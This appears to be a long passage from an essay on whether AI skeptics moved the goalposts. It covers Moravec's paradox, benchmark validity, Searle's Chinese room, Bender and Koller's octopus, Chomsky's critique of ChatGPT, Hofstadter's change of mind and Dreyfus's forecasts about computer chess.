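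*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) refines this argument. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, writes that a skill's evolutionary age alone does not make it hard for machines, because basic communication is an old skill and computers exchange information far faster than people do. Natural selection must also have acted strongly on the skill. Where it has, people have similar abilities, and they judge a task easy when the best performers are not far ahead of everyone else. Chess looks harder than walking because the gap between the champion and the ordinary player is enormous.

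Machines should therefore take over tasks with such gaps sooner, if there is enough data to train them. In December 2024 Erdil expected them to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and novel writing before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Success in mathematics has come early, as Erdil expected. A skeptic who calls chess a poor test on these grounds should also call theorem proving a poor test before a machine succeeds at it, and look for a better test in manual work.

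The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is real. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind because they find them uninteresting. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, so the pattern appears whether or not it holds in general.

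Narayanan also says that the paradox predicts badly. People used to cite computer vision as hard for machines, but stopped after object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Robotics could see a similar breakthrough at any time. Narayanan suspects that machines do well where they can get quick and accurate feedback, as they can in chess but not in law. Erdil's rule and Narayanan's suggestion lead to the same predictions about chess and formal proof, but different ones about novels, which are recent in evolutionary terms but which no program can mark right or wrong.

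### Skill and learning new skills

Chollet quoted McCorduck's complaint about the chorus of critics and answered that it confuses a skill with the process that produces it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. A machine can get the same skill from knowledge its designers build in, or from far more practice than any person could have. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

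Chollet concluded that skill at a task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its built-in knowledge (its "priors"), its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

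His measure of that last quantity, generalization difficulty, uses H, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Take the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples, and the shortest that does well enough on the real test. Then

generalization difficulty = H(test program, given the practice program) ÷ H(test program).

Suppose the test program is 1,000 digits long. If 50 more digits are enough to turn the practice program into the test program, the difficulty is 0.05, and a system can rely mostly on what it practised. If it takes 900, the difficulty is 0.9, and the system has to work out almost everything anew.

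In Lakatos's terms this is more than an excuse, because Chollet gave up games as evidence, said what would replace them, and published a set of puzzles, the ARC benchmark, to test for it. But on his view no single proof or novel, however good, could show that a machine is intelligent.

Others question whether Chollet chose the right substitute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one form intelligence takes but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built from one class of abstract puzzles may measure only skill at those puzzles. Chollet did not claim to have found the only correct definition. If ARC also turns out to be a poor test, his next proposal will deserve less trust, as any other skeptic's would.

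### Whether today's benchmarks are any better

Benchmarks have largely taken over the role chess once had. AI researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were the same as abilities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is meant to represent.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Most papers defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Some benchmarks reuse questions from school mathematics competitions that forbid calculators and so use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on these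 questions does not predict how a model will perform with larger numbers. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks resembled those from knowledge benchmarks about as much as rankings within each group resembled each other. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

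One benchmark meant to measure social bias seems to measure mostly reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and scores on the benchmark correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

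Skeptics can cite all this to argue that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark may not show reasoning. Enthusiasts can read the same result as a possible sign of general ability, by analogy with people. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists take that as a sign of general ability, so models that both reason well and know a lot may have one too. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out such an ability, so their result does not settle which reading is right.

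Failing a poor test is also weak evidence that a machine lacks an ability. In the chess example, if only a machine with general ability is likely to win, a loss lowers the chance that the machine has it from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If a machine using search alone would win with probability 0.8, a loss lowers that chance only to about 5 per cent. A skeptic who cited low benchmark scores as proof that models could not reason, then called the benchmark worthless once scores were high, has to withdraw the earlier argument too.

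## The defence that the claim was about understanding, not performance

Some skeptics say that a machine could do everything a person does and still understand none of it. They never offered a test for machines to pass, so they are not moving the goalposts when they repeat this claim after every milestone.

People also distinguish understanding from performance outside AI. A singer can learn an Italian aria by ear and pronounce every word perfectly without knowing what it is about. The audience would learn nothing more about whether the singer knows Italian from a second flawless performance.

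### Jefferson's sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson took this position in his 1949 lecture *The mind of mechanical man*, where he said that no mechanism could feel pleasure or grief. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and also know that it had written the piece. Jefferson did not say that machines would write bad sonnets. He thought it would be easy to build a machine that merely signalled emotions, so a chatbot telling its user that it feels sad would not have surprised him.

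Turing answered him the following year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He pointed out that if only inner feeling counts, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice we politely assume that everyone thinks, and Turing expected Jefferson to accept a test for machines rather than doubt that his colleagues think. Goncalves (2020) argues that this test, the imitation game, came out of a controversy with Jefferson, Hartree (a physicist) and Michael Polanyi (a chemist and philosopher).

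Turing's test for understanding was the oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep this up. Developers took another seventy years to build such a machine.

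Jefferson's side can still reasonably reply that we have better grounds than politeness for believing that other people feel, since they have brains and histories like our own. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, which is full of talk about feelings, so a model would talk about feelings whether or not it had any. Its words are therefore weaker evidence of feeling than the same words from a person.

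### Searle's room

The American philosopher John Searle turned the position into an argument in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a program for answering written questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. People pass in questions, and he follows the program's rules for matching symbols to other symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

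According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's case rests on the claims that brains cause minds and that syntax is not enough for semantics. Syntax means rules for handling symbols by their shape, and semantics means what the symbols are about. His target was "strong AI", the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

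Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument most often reply that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese although he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. The critics say that he would then contain a second system that understands Chinese, much as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. They and Searle disagree about whether our intuition about the man is a good guide to a process he carries out without understanding it, and no experiment on a chatbot would settle that.

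Searle applied the argument to Deep Blue in a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. ImperialViolet's *Jon Searle I Married a Computer* (2002), a critical blog post, quotes him asking what the machine was supposed to be thinking about. He answered that it could not be thinking about chess, because it had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for chess positions. The blogger objected that a man who applied the rules of chess to symbols that meant nothing to him would gradually recognize patterns and become good at it, and asked when he would really be playing chess.

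But few people argued that Deep Blue could think. Kurzweil complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had never cited Deep Blue as evidence of superior intelligence, and had only compared how humans and machines approach chess. The blog post *Computers won’t be reading Plato any time soon, Part 2* agreed with Searle that Deep Blue was unintelligent in the same way as a pocket calculator.

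Language models do not weaken Searle's Chinese room argument. Given enough time, a person could in principle do a model's arithmetic with a pencil, and would not learn Chinese by doing so. Searle could therefore describe a 2026 model exactly as he described the program in the room.

### What an untouchable claim costs

In its pure form this claim forecasts nothing about what machines will do. Suppose that a skeptic is 95 per cent sure that a certain machine does not understand Chinese, and believes that it would have a 70 per cent chance of passing a Chinese exam whether it understood or not. If it passes, the chance that it lacks understanding is

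0.95 × 0.7 ÷ (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.7) = 0.95,

exactly as before. Any other pass rate gives the same answer, as long as it is the same with and without understanding.

Popper would not have called an untestable claim about understanding scientific, but such a claim can still be true and can matter. For example, whether a machine can suffer affects how we should treat it, regardless of how well it plays chess.

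Skeptics who say that success could never show understanding must also give up using failures as evidence that understanding is missing. If the machine had failed the exam, the calculation would again have returned 95 per cent. This is hard to accept, because a machine's blunders are the most vivid way to persuade people that it doesn't know what it is talking about. Many of these skeptics have gone on to predict what machines without understanding would get wrong, as the mathematician Roger Penrose did about mathematics, and those predictions can fail.

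### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, made the best-known argument of this kind about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. The paper distinguished form from meaning. Form is the marks, sounds or bytes of a language, and meaning is the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, because it has access only to the forms.

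They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that one day it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages the small talk, and when the other castaway describes building a catapult for coconuts, it gets by with encouraging remarks. Then a bear chases the castaway, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what the words refer to.

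The octopus thought experiment is a poor guide to language models because the octopus lacks two things at once. It has no contact with the world above water, and it has never overheard a conversation about bears. A language model has read an enormous amount about bears, sticks, rope and leverage, written by people who had handled some of them. The octopus may fail because it lacks text rather than contact, and we can't tell which from the thought experiment.

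The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". On this reading, a good answer about the bear would not prove that the octopus understood, and the claim is as hard to refute by performance as Searle's. But Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, prompts about the bear and the words "Three plus five equals", and got useless continuations. They wrote that the sum was beyond "the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only on text.

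That sentence said what a method could not do, and it was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in May, had also learned only to predict text, but it got more than 90 per cent of three-digit subtractions right when the prompt included some worked examples. It had not simply memorized the answers. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who thought GPT-3 merely imitated its sources, notes that OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 such subtractions and found two.

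Bender and Koller had said that arithmetic requires connecting language to something outside it, and that text alone never provides that connection. They could no longer hold both views. One way out is to say that arithmetic was a bad example. The rules for combining number words come close to fixing what the words mean, so a system that gets every sum right has little left to learn about "three" except that it applies to objects such as coconuts. The word "bear" is different, because someone could read about bears for years and still fail to recognize one.

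Today's chatbots will give the castaway sensible advice, but they do not test the claim about text alone, because developers also train them on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller allowed that a system with such additional information might learn some meaning. GPT-3 was a fairer test because it was trained only on text.

Bender has kept to the general argument. She was still teaching it in 2023, and in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she maintained that chatbots produce text without understanding it. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, Weil (2023) presents the octopus paper as an early warning. Weil's list of what followed includes racist rants from one chatbot and "perfectly decent college essays" from another. Bender's argument is consistent with both outcomes, so it did not predict either.

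Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. The 480 who answered were almost evenly divided, with 51 per cent agreeing.

### Stubborn John

In March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued in a *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, that the human mind looks for explanations while programs like ChatGPT only describe and predict (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). Someone who lets go of an apple can report that it falls or predict that it will, but explaining the fall means adding that it would not have happened without gravity. They also wrote that the programs' "ineradicable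 defects" place significant limits on what they can do, so their claim was about performance as well as understanding.

One of their examples was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people cannot reason with John. They suggested that a program might take it to mean that John refuses to talk to anyone, and explained how the mistake could arise. "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate", which means that he ate something or other. If a program treats "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" in the same way, the shortened version should mean that John won't talk to someone or other.

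This is a clever account of how a crude pattern-matcher could go wrong. But the essay prints a long conversation with ChatGPT about Mars and gives no sign that the authors tried the sentence about John on it. Current models read that sentence correctly. The authors wrote that a program "may well" get it wrong, so they have the same excuse as Hut, who said "may" about Go. They did not hedge when they said that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". Models can now give those explanations too, although Chomsky could fairly answer that linguists worked them out first and the models were trained on their work.

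They also called the programs "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". As a prediction about output, this has failed. A chatbot can say what the apple would do without gravity, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 shows that the hypothesis could not be false. If the claim is about what lies behind the output, it is the same as Searle's, and neither example bears on it.

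The essay included one directly testable version of the claim, that these programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small models on ordinary English and on artificial versions of it that no human community could speak, for instance with the words shuffled or with grammar that depended on counting word positions. The models learned the impossible versions less well. This is evidence against the essay's claim, but it is not conclusive because the models were much smaller than ChatGPT.

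Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. It listed arguments on both sides and said that it had no perspective of its own. "The False Promise of ChatGPT" called this "moral indifference born of unintelligence". But the article had just explained that ChatGPT's programmers restricted what it could contribute on controversial subjects, because Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay had flooded the internet with racist and misogynistic posts. If the company trained ChatGPT to be evasive, its evasions reflect the company's choice and are weak evidence of what the program could do.

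Chomsky had a stroke in June 2023 that badly affected his speech, so nobody should read his silence since then as a retreat.

### What fried eggs eat for breakfast

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, argued openly from blunders. He and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 absurd questions, and it answered them as if they made sense. Hofstadter's 2022 essay in *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, lists nine of the exchanges. GPT-3 answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, that a violin breaks into four parts if a jelly bean falls on it, and that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind them.

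*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* soon reported a different result. Its author told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to any nonsensical question, then flipped a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a sensible one or one of Hofstadter and Bender's. In a single run, GPT-3 reliably told the two apart. The author also noted that one of the nine questions, about the record for walking across the English Channel, is less absurd than it sounds, because a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole way through the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

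A reader of that post objected that the warning made the task far easier, and that someone who knows what a bridge is would not need it. People seldom ask nonsensical questions, so GPT-3's starting estimate of the chance that a question is nonsense might be 1 in 10,000. To become 80 per cent sure, it would need evidence about 40,000 times as likely to come from a nonsensical question as from a sensible one. If the instructions raise the starting chance to one in three, evidence 8 times as likely is enough. A simple trick could supply that, such as detecting that the words "transport" and "Egypt" rarely go together as they do in the question about the bridge.

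Other people got mixed results even with the warning. One found that GPT-3 dismissed a sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense, although another run with different settings produced names. When Davis tried the prompt, GPT-3 correctly replied "yo be real" to a question about the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but replied that it didn't know when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

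The objection about the warning became much weaker within six months. When ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, commenters on the post reported that it handled the questions without any warning. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* reports a later test of some of them on GPT-4, which got them right. Models still invent facts, but these questions no longer trick them.

Hofstadter wrote in 2022 that a combination of networks for seeing, hearing, acting and using language might eventually form flexible concepts and recognize absurd questions. ChatGPT recognized absurd questions sooner than he had expected, and with text alone.

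### Hofstadter changes his mind

Unlike Searle, Hofstadter had always thought that a computer could in principle do what a brain does, since a brain is matter obeying physical laws, and he opposed philosophers who called this impossible. He doubted only that anyone would manage it soon. He took GPT-3's bad answers as evidence that it had no concepts, so good answers could be evidence that a machine had them.

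In a mid-2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, which Global Nerdy's *Douglas Hofstadter, “Gödel, Escher, Bach” and his take* (2023) recommended, Hofstadter described having "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to come near the human mind, but now he wavered between five years and twenty. He had also believed that deep thinking could not come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, which is how he understood language models to work. He said his surprise "just shows that I'm naive". He wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had supposed when he wrote his books.

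He still thought systems like GPT-4 made too many mistakes to be called more intelligent than people. He left open when a machine would deserve the word "I", although he felt the newest ones came closer. Around the same time, he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

This was a full update, since Hofstadter named his old belief, his new one and the evidence that changed his mind. It was less sudden than the headlines suggested. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, heard him tell Google researchers in 2014 that he was terrified, and chess programs and software that composed music had shocked him before that. His 2022 essay therefore showed only one side of what he thought. His change of mind does not prove that the new view is right. He was honest about his reasons, but his fear is not evidence of how soon machines will overtake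 people, and he admitted that he could not say when they would.

Hofstadter's later statements show the same combination. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* reports his reply to a reader who was sure a chatbot had shown signs of consciousness. He had received many such messages and was not persuaded. But he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that today's AI still frightened him and that humanity was "playing with fire". In about 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", asking whether the machines that succeed us would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he was considering 2033. He declined to give Horgan a time frame, so the 2033 date is better read as a sign of alarm than as a forecast.

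## Chess and Go: what had the skeptics actually claimed?

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whom Dennett accused of moving the goalposts, had been criticizing AI in print for more than thirty years when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Many people remembered him as having said that computers could not play chess. He correctly denied ever saying so, but he did not mention that some of his forecasts about chess had been wrong.

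### What Dreyfus wrote in 1965

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus checked progress on Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. A program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had then written a program for the full board, which lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Two years before the forecast's deadline, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

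Dreyfus's explanation was that a good player does two different things. One is "counting out", or going through moves and replies one by one, as a program does. But before counting, the player has already "zeroed in" on part of the board, for example by noticing that an enemy rook has no defender. Simon believed that players zero in by a fast unconscious search. Dreyfus objected that if people had such a search, they would let it run until it found the best move instead of switching to slow conscious counting just when the position became interesting. He thought that information from the whole board shapes what catches the player's eye, although the player never considers most of it.

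Dreyfus said that computers could only count out lines of play. Chess has far too many lines to count them all, so programmers used *heuristics*, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves. A program that ignores queen sacrifices will miss the rare one that wins. Dreyfus concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot".

Dreyfus meant particular games of chess, not kinds of game, so his claim is weaker than it sounds. Champions sometimes lose games, so a computer could have taken the title without refuting it. He then weakened the claim further, writing that for finite formal games like chess this was "only a practical objection", because in principle a computer could work out every line to the end.

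A few pages later Dreyfus raised a more serious difficulty. To choose between positions, a program has to score them, which requires defining things like danger to a piece. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether capturing it would expose a king to check, who is ahead and who is attacking, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A simple definition produces crude play, but if the programmer keeps refining it, it becomes circular and the program never arrives at a move. At that point, he wrote, the limits of a heuristic program become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". People avoid this circularity by making their idea of danger only as precise as the moment requires.

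The two positions are consistent. A computer that examined everything could play perfect chess, but nobody could build one fast enough, and programs that took shortcuts would sooner or later hit a limit. Dreyfus did not say how well a program could play before reaching that limit, and he admitted he did not know how refined its definitions would have to be even for mediocre chess. Deep Blue's victory therefore did not disprove the argument about the circle, but it showed how little the circle mattered. A program that looks far enough ahead can manage with a crude definition of danger, because if a piece is in danger, one of the lines it examines will include the capture.

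### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus was less cautious when he came to say what computers would achieve. He divided intelligent activity into four areas, which the following table gives in shortened form:

| Area | What it depends on | Games | Other examples | Kind of program | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Repetition, without regard to meaning | Memory games | Word-by-word translation | Decision tree, list search | Good |
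| Non-formal | Meaning and context that nobody spells out | Riddles | Translating a natural language, recognizing distorted patterns | None | "Totally intractable" |
| Simple formal | Explicit rules | Nim, checkers | Reading a typed page | Complete calculation, or a search of limited depth | Good |
| Complex formal | Explicit rules and practice | Chess, Go | Theorems in mathematics that no mechanical procedure can settle | Search that heuristics cut down | Open "to only a small extent" |

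In his summary, Hubert Dreyfus wrote that significant developments in the non-formal and complex formal areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and the only prototype he knew of was the human brain. This was a forecast, though it gave no date, and it covered chess and Go as well as translation. Deep Blue was an ordinary digital computer, only much faster, so the forecast was wrong about chess by any reasonable reading of "significant".

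In a footnote, Dreyfus came close to seeing how his prediction would fail. He pointed out that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, in chess, checkers and logic, those without had done as well or better. One could have inferred that faster computers would win by brute-force search alone, but Dreyfus inferred from the slow progress of the previous few years that "the boundary may be near", though he granted that only experiments could settle how far faster machines would get.

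### Mac Hack and Papert's dilemma

Two years later Dreyfus played against Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and lost. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught, arranged the game. SIGART, an AI newsletter, printed the moves under Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. According to Papert's polemical draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

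He was right about the sentence. The game was also weak evidence of the program's strength, since Dreyfus was a weak player. He later called himself "a rank amateur", and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, written by a chess coach, calls even that too generous and rates him a beginner.

Papert, however, had also noticed Dreyfus's forecast, and he asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it had not won the world championship and did not think like a person, he had no grounds for calling AI researchers deluded, since most of them were aiming only at ordinary human competence. If he said yes, he had been wrong about chess, and readers would want to know whether the mistake was his alone or came from his method, which was to treat a few years of disappointing results as evidence of a permanent limit. He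 had used the same method on translation and pattern recognition.

Papert also checked Dreyfus's arithmetic on checkers. Dreyfus had put the game in the easy formal area partly because a program could supposedly explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert said that a checkers player has about seven legal moves in a typical position. Even with five, looking twenty moves ahead means 5²⁰ lines, or about 95 trillion, and a computer that spent a millionth of a second on each would need three years to choose a move. Checkers programs took shortcuts much as chess programs did. The games differed in size, and Papert complained that Dreyfus never thought about size. Even if AI programs had failed on the computers of the day, he wrote, one could still ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

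This was the best point anybody made against Dreyfus on chess, and thirty years of faster computers proved it right. Papert was less reliable on the other side. Dreyfus quoted him defending Simon's forecast of a computer champion as a reasonable statement of a near-term goal.

### The later editions

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) admitted the defeat but took some of the credit for the program. He wrote that by exposing the gap between promises and results, he had embarrassed AI researchers into finally producing "a reasonably competent program". His answer to Papert's question was close to a no. He wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", had lost every tournament game in the past two years, and was at best a class C amateur, a modest grade of tournament player. Given the limitations of digital computers, he added, "this is just what one would expect".

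Chess programs instead kept improving for the next twenty-five years, on digital computers, until one beat the champion. This passage is worse for Dreyfus than the often-quoted line about amateur chess, because here he attributed a pause in progress to a limit of the machines.

Two chess masters shared his doubts at the time. He cited Adriaan de Groot, who had written in 1964 that he had little hope of substantial improvement in chess programs, and Eliot Hearst, who thought Mac Hack's results gave de Groot no reason to reconsider. He also pointed out a worse exaggeration by an enthusiast, the leading British AI researcher Donald Michie, who had announced in 1968 that "today machines can play chess at championship level".

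The retitled edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), narrowed its target to what the philosopher John Haugeland called Good Old-Fashioned AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by programming a computer with facts and rules. Dreyfus described his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that this approach would fail, openly acknowledging that he had kept his conclusion while changing the arguments for it. He had appealed to people's sense of the whole situation, then to practical know-how, then to his brother Stuart's account of how experts stop following the rules they learned as beginners. The brothers had also suggested that the brain might store something like holograms, an idea he now called "somewhat vague and implausible".

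Neural networks then came back into fashion, and they suited Dreyfus because nobody has to write down their rules. He concluded that a computer running one was not the kind of symbol system he had attacked, but he left open whether networks could be intelligent and warned that their early successes might not generalize. Between 1965 and 1992, he had narrowed what he ruled out from digital computers to programs made of facts and rules, which can run on the same computers.

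He had partly anticipated this. In 1965 he granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations for its physics and chemistry, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Artificial neural networks use only the general idea of many simple units with adjustable connections and don't solve those equations, so he had not considered that possibility.

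Dreyfus called rule-based AI a degenerating research programme, using Lakatos's term. By Lakatos's standard, Dreyfus's own 1992 revision does fairly well. He predicted that Cyc, a project to write down the millions of facts that make up common sense, would fail, and that the dream behind it would very probably be over by the end of the century. The systems that eventually learned to converse were trained networks, not collections of common-sense facts entered by hand.

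### The evening after Deep Blue won

On 12 May 1997, the day after Kasparov lost the match, Margaret Warner interviewed Dreyfus, Dennett and Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, on the American television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer.

Dreyfus called the result a significant achievement but said it had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent like us. He argued that chess is cut off from the rest of human life, so a fast enough computer can run through its possibilities, and that "everybody knew" computers would win eventually. In everyday life, where relevance and meaning matter, he said computers had always behaved miserably.

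Dennett replied that this was the moment for skeptics "to start moving the goal posts", and that Dreyfus was doing just that. Edgar Allan Poe had been sure 150 years earlier that no machine could play chess, Dennett said, and Dreyfus had been equally sure thirty years earlier and had written so in the earlier edition of his book. Dennett found the idea that the informal world is special interesting, but said people would have to wait and see. He argued that people use the word "intuition" when they don't know how something is done, and that if nobody had known how Deep Blue worked, its intuition would have impressed everyone.

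Dreyfus answered that the trouble was more than a gap in present knowledge. People make sense of things through having bodies. They move forward more easily than backward, and insults make them angry. Such things can be written down as facts, but he thought the facts rested on an understanding that nobody could fully write down. He answered the accusation by saying, "I never said that computers couldn't play chess," and quoting his sentence from 1965. By his count, he had put up with the story for 35 years. He had said from the beginning that chess was a formal game and that computers could in principle play it at world champion level.

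Friedel said that Kasparov cared about performance. If the opponent is hidden behind a curtain, people will call the play intelligent if they find a human there and mere number crunching if they find a box. Dennett agreed. When Warner asked whether Deep Blue had been capable of trying to trick Kasparov, Dennett said "Certainly." Dreyfus said no, it was brute force. But he was willing to accept performance as the standard, as long as people remembered that this was performance in a closed, formal domain.

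Dennett considered chess programming a side branch of AI, largely for Dreyfus's reasons. He was working with Rodney Brooks at MIT on a humanoid robot called Cog, and he agreed that real intelligence had to develop in a body. He asked Dreyfus to name a few tasks that Cog would never be able to do, and to promise not to change the criteria later or complain that the robot had done them in the wrong style.

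With seconds left, Warner asked for two tasks. Dreyfus gave one, saying that Cog would not be able to understand natural language if its designers programmed it to follow symbolic rules instead of imitating the brain. He said a computer that simulated the way neurons work might well be intelligent.

### Who was right

Dennett misreported Dreyfus as saying that no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus did not say this in his 1965 paper or in his 1972 book's account of chess programs. The charge that he later moved the goalposts to natural language also fails, because in 1965 he had already placed natural language in a harder area than chess.

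Dreyfus also misreported his own earlier claims. He had allowed from the start that a computer could master chess in principle, but he had not said that everybody knew it would happen. He had expected digital computers to make only a little progress in chess, and he had seen a stalled program as confirmation. His case to Warner would have been strong if he had said that he was wrong about the pace of computer chess and right about its importance.

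The answer about Cog has held up better than the 1965 forecast. The programs that now hold conversations and translate between dozens of languages are trained neural networks, and no system built from hand-written rules has come close to them. In 1965 Dreyfus listed no kind of program for translating natural language, and insisted that machines able to do such things "could not be digital computers". Neural networks running on digital computers have since proved that wrong. Dennett guessed that people would probably be able to reproduce our competence in the informal world on a computer. That looks right for language, but it is still an open question for living in the world as Cog was supposed to.

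Dennett might have complained that Dreyfus's condition was about style. The condition also leaves some room for argument, because a language model imitates the brain only loosely. But Dreyfus had just accepted performance as the standard, so he could not have fallen back on Searle's position that a machine might speak perfectly and understand nothing. He had also named the method he doubted before anyone knew which method would work.

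### Other people who were wrong about chess

Hofstadter had predicted in 1979 that only a program with general intelligence would beat everyone at chess. He relied partly on Hearst, a chess master whom Dreyfus had also cited. Hearst argued that strong players recognize kinds of position and the plans that go with them, and that programs without this ability would never reach the highest level. Dreyfus and Hofstadter disagreed about how far digital computers could go, but both used Hearst's description of how people play. That description may well have been accurate, but it did not follow that a machine had to play the same way.

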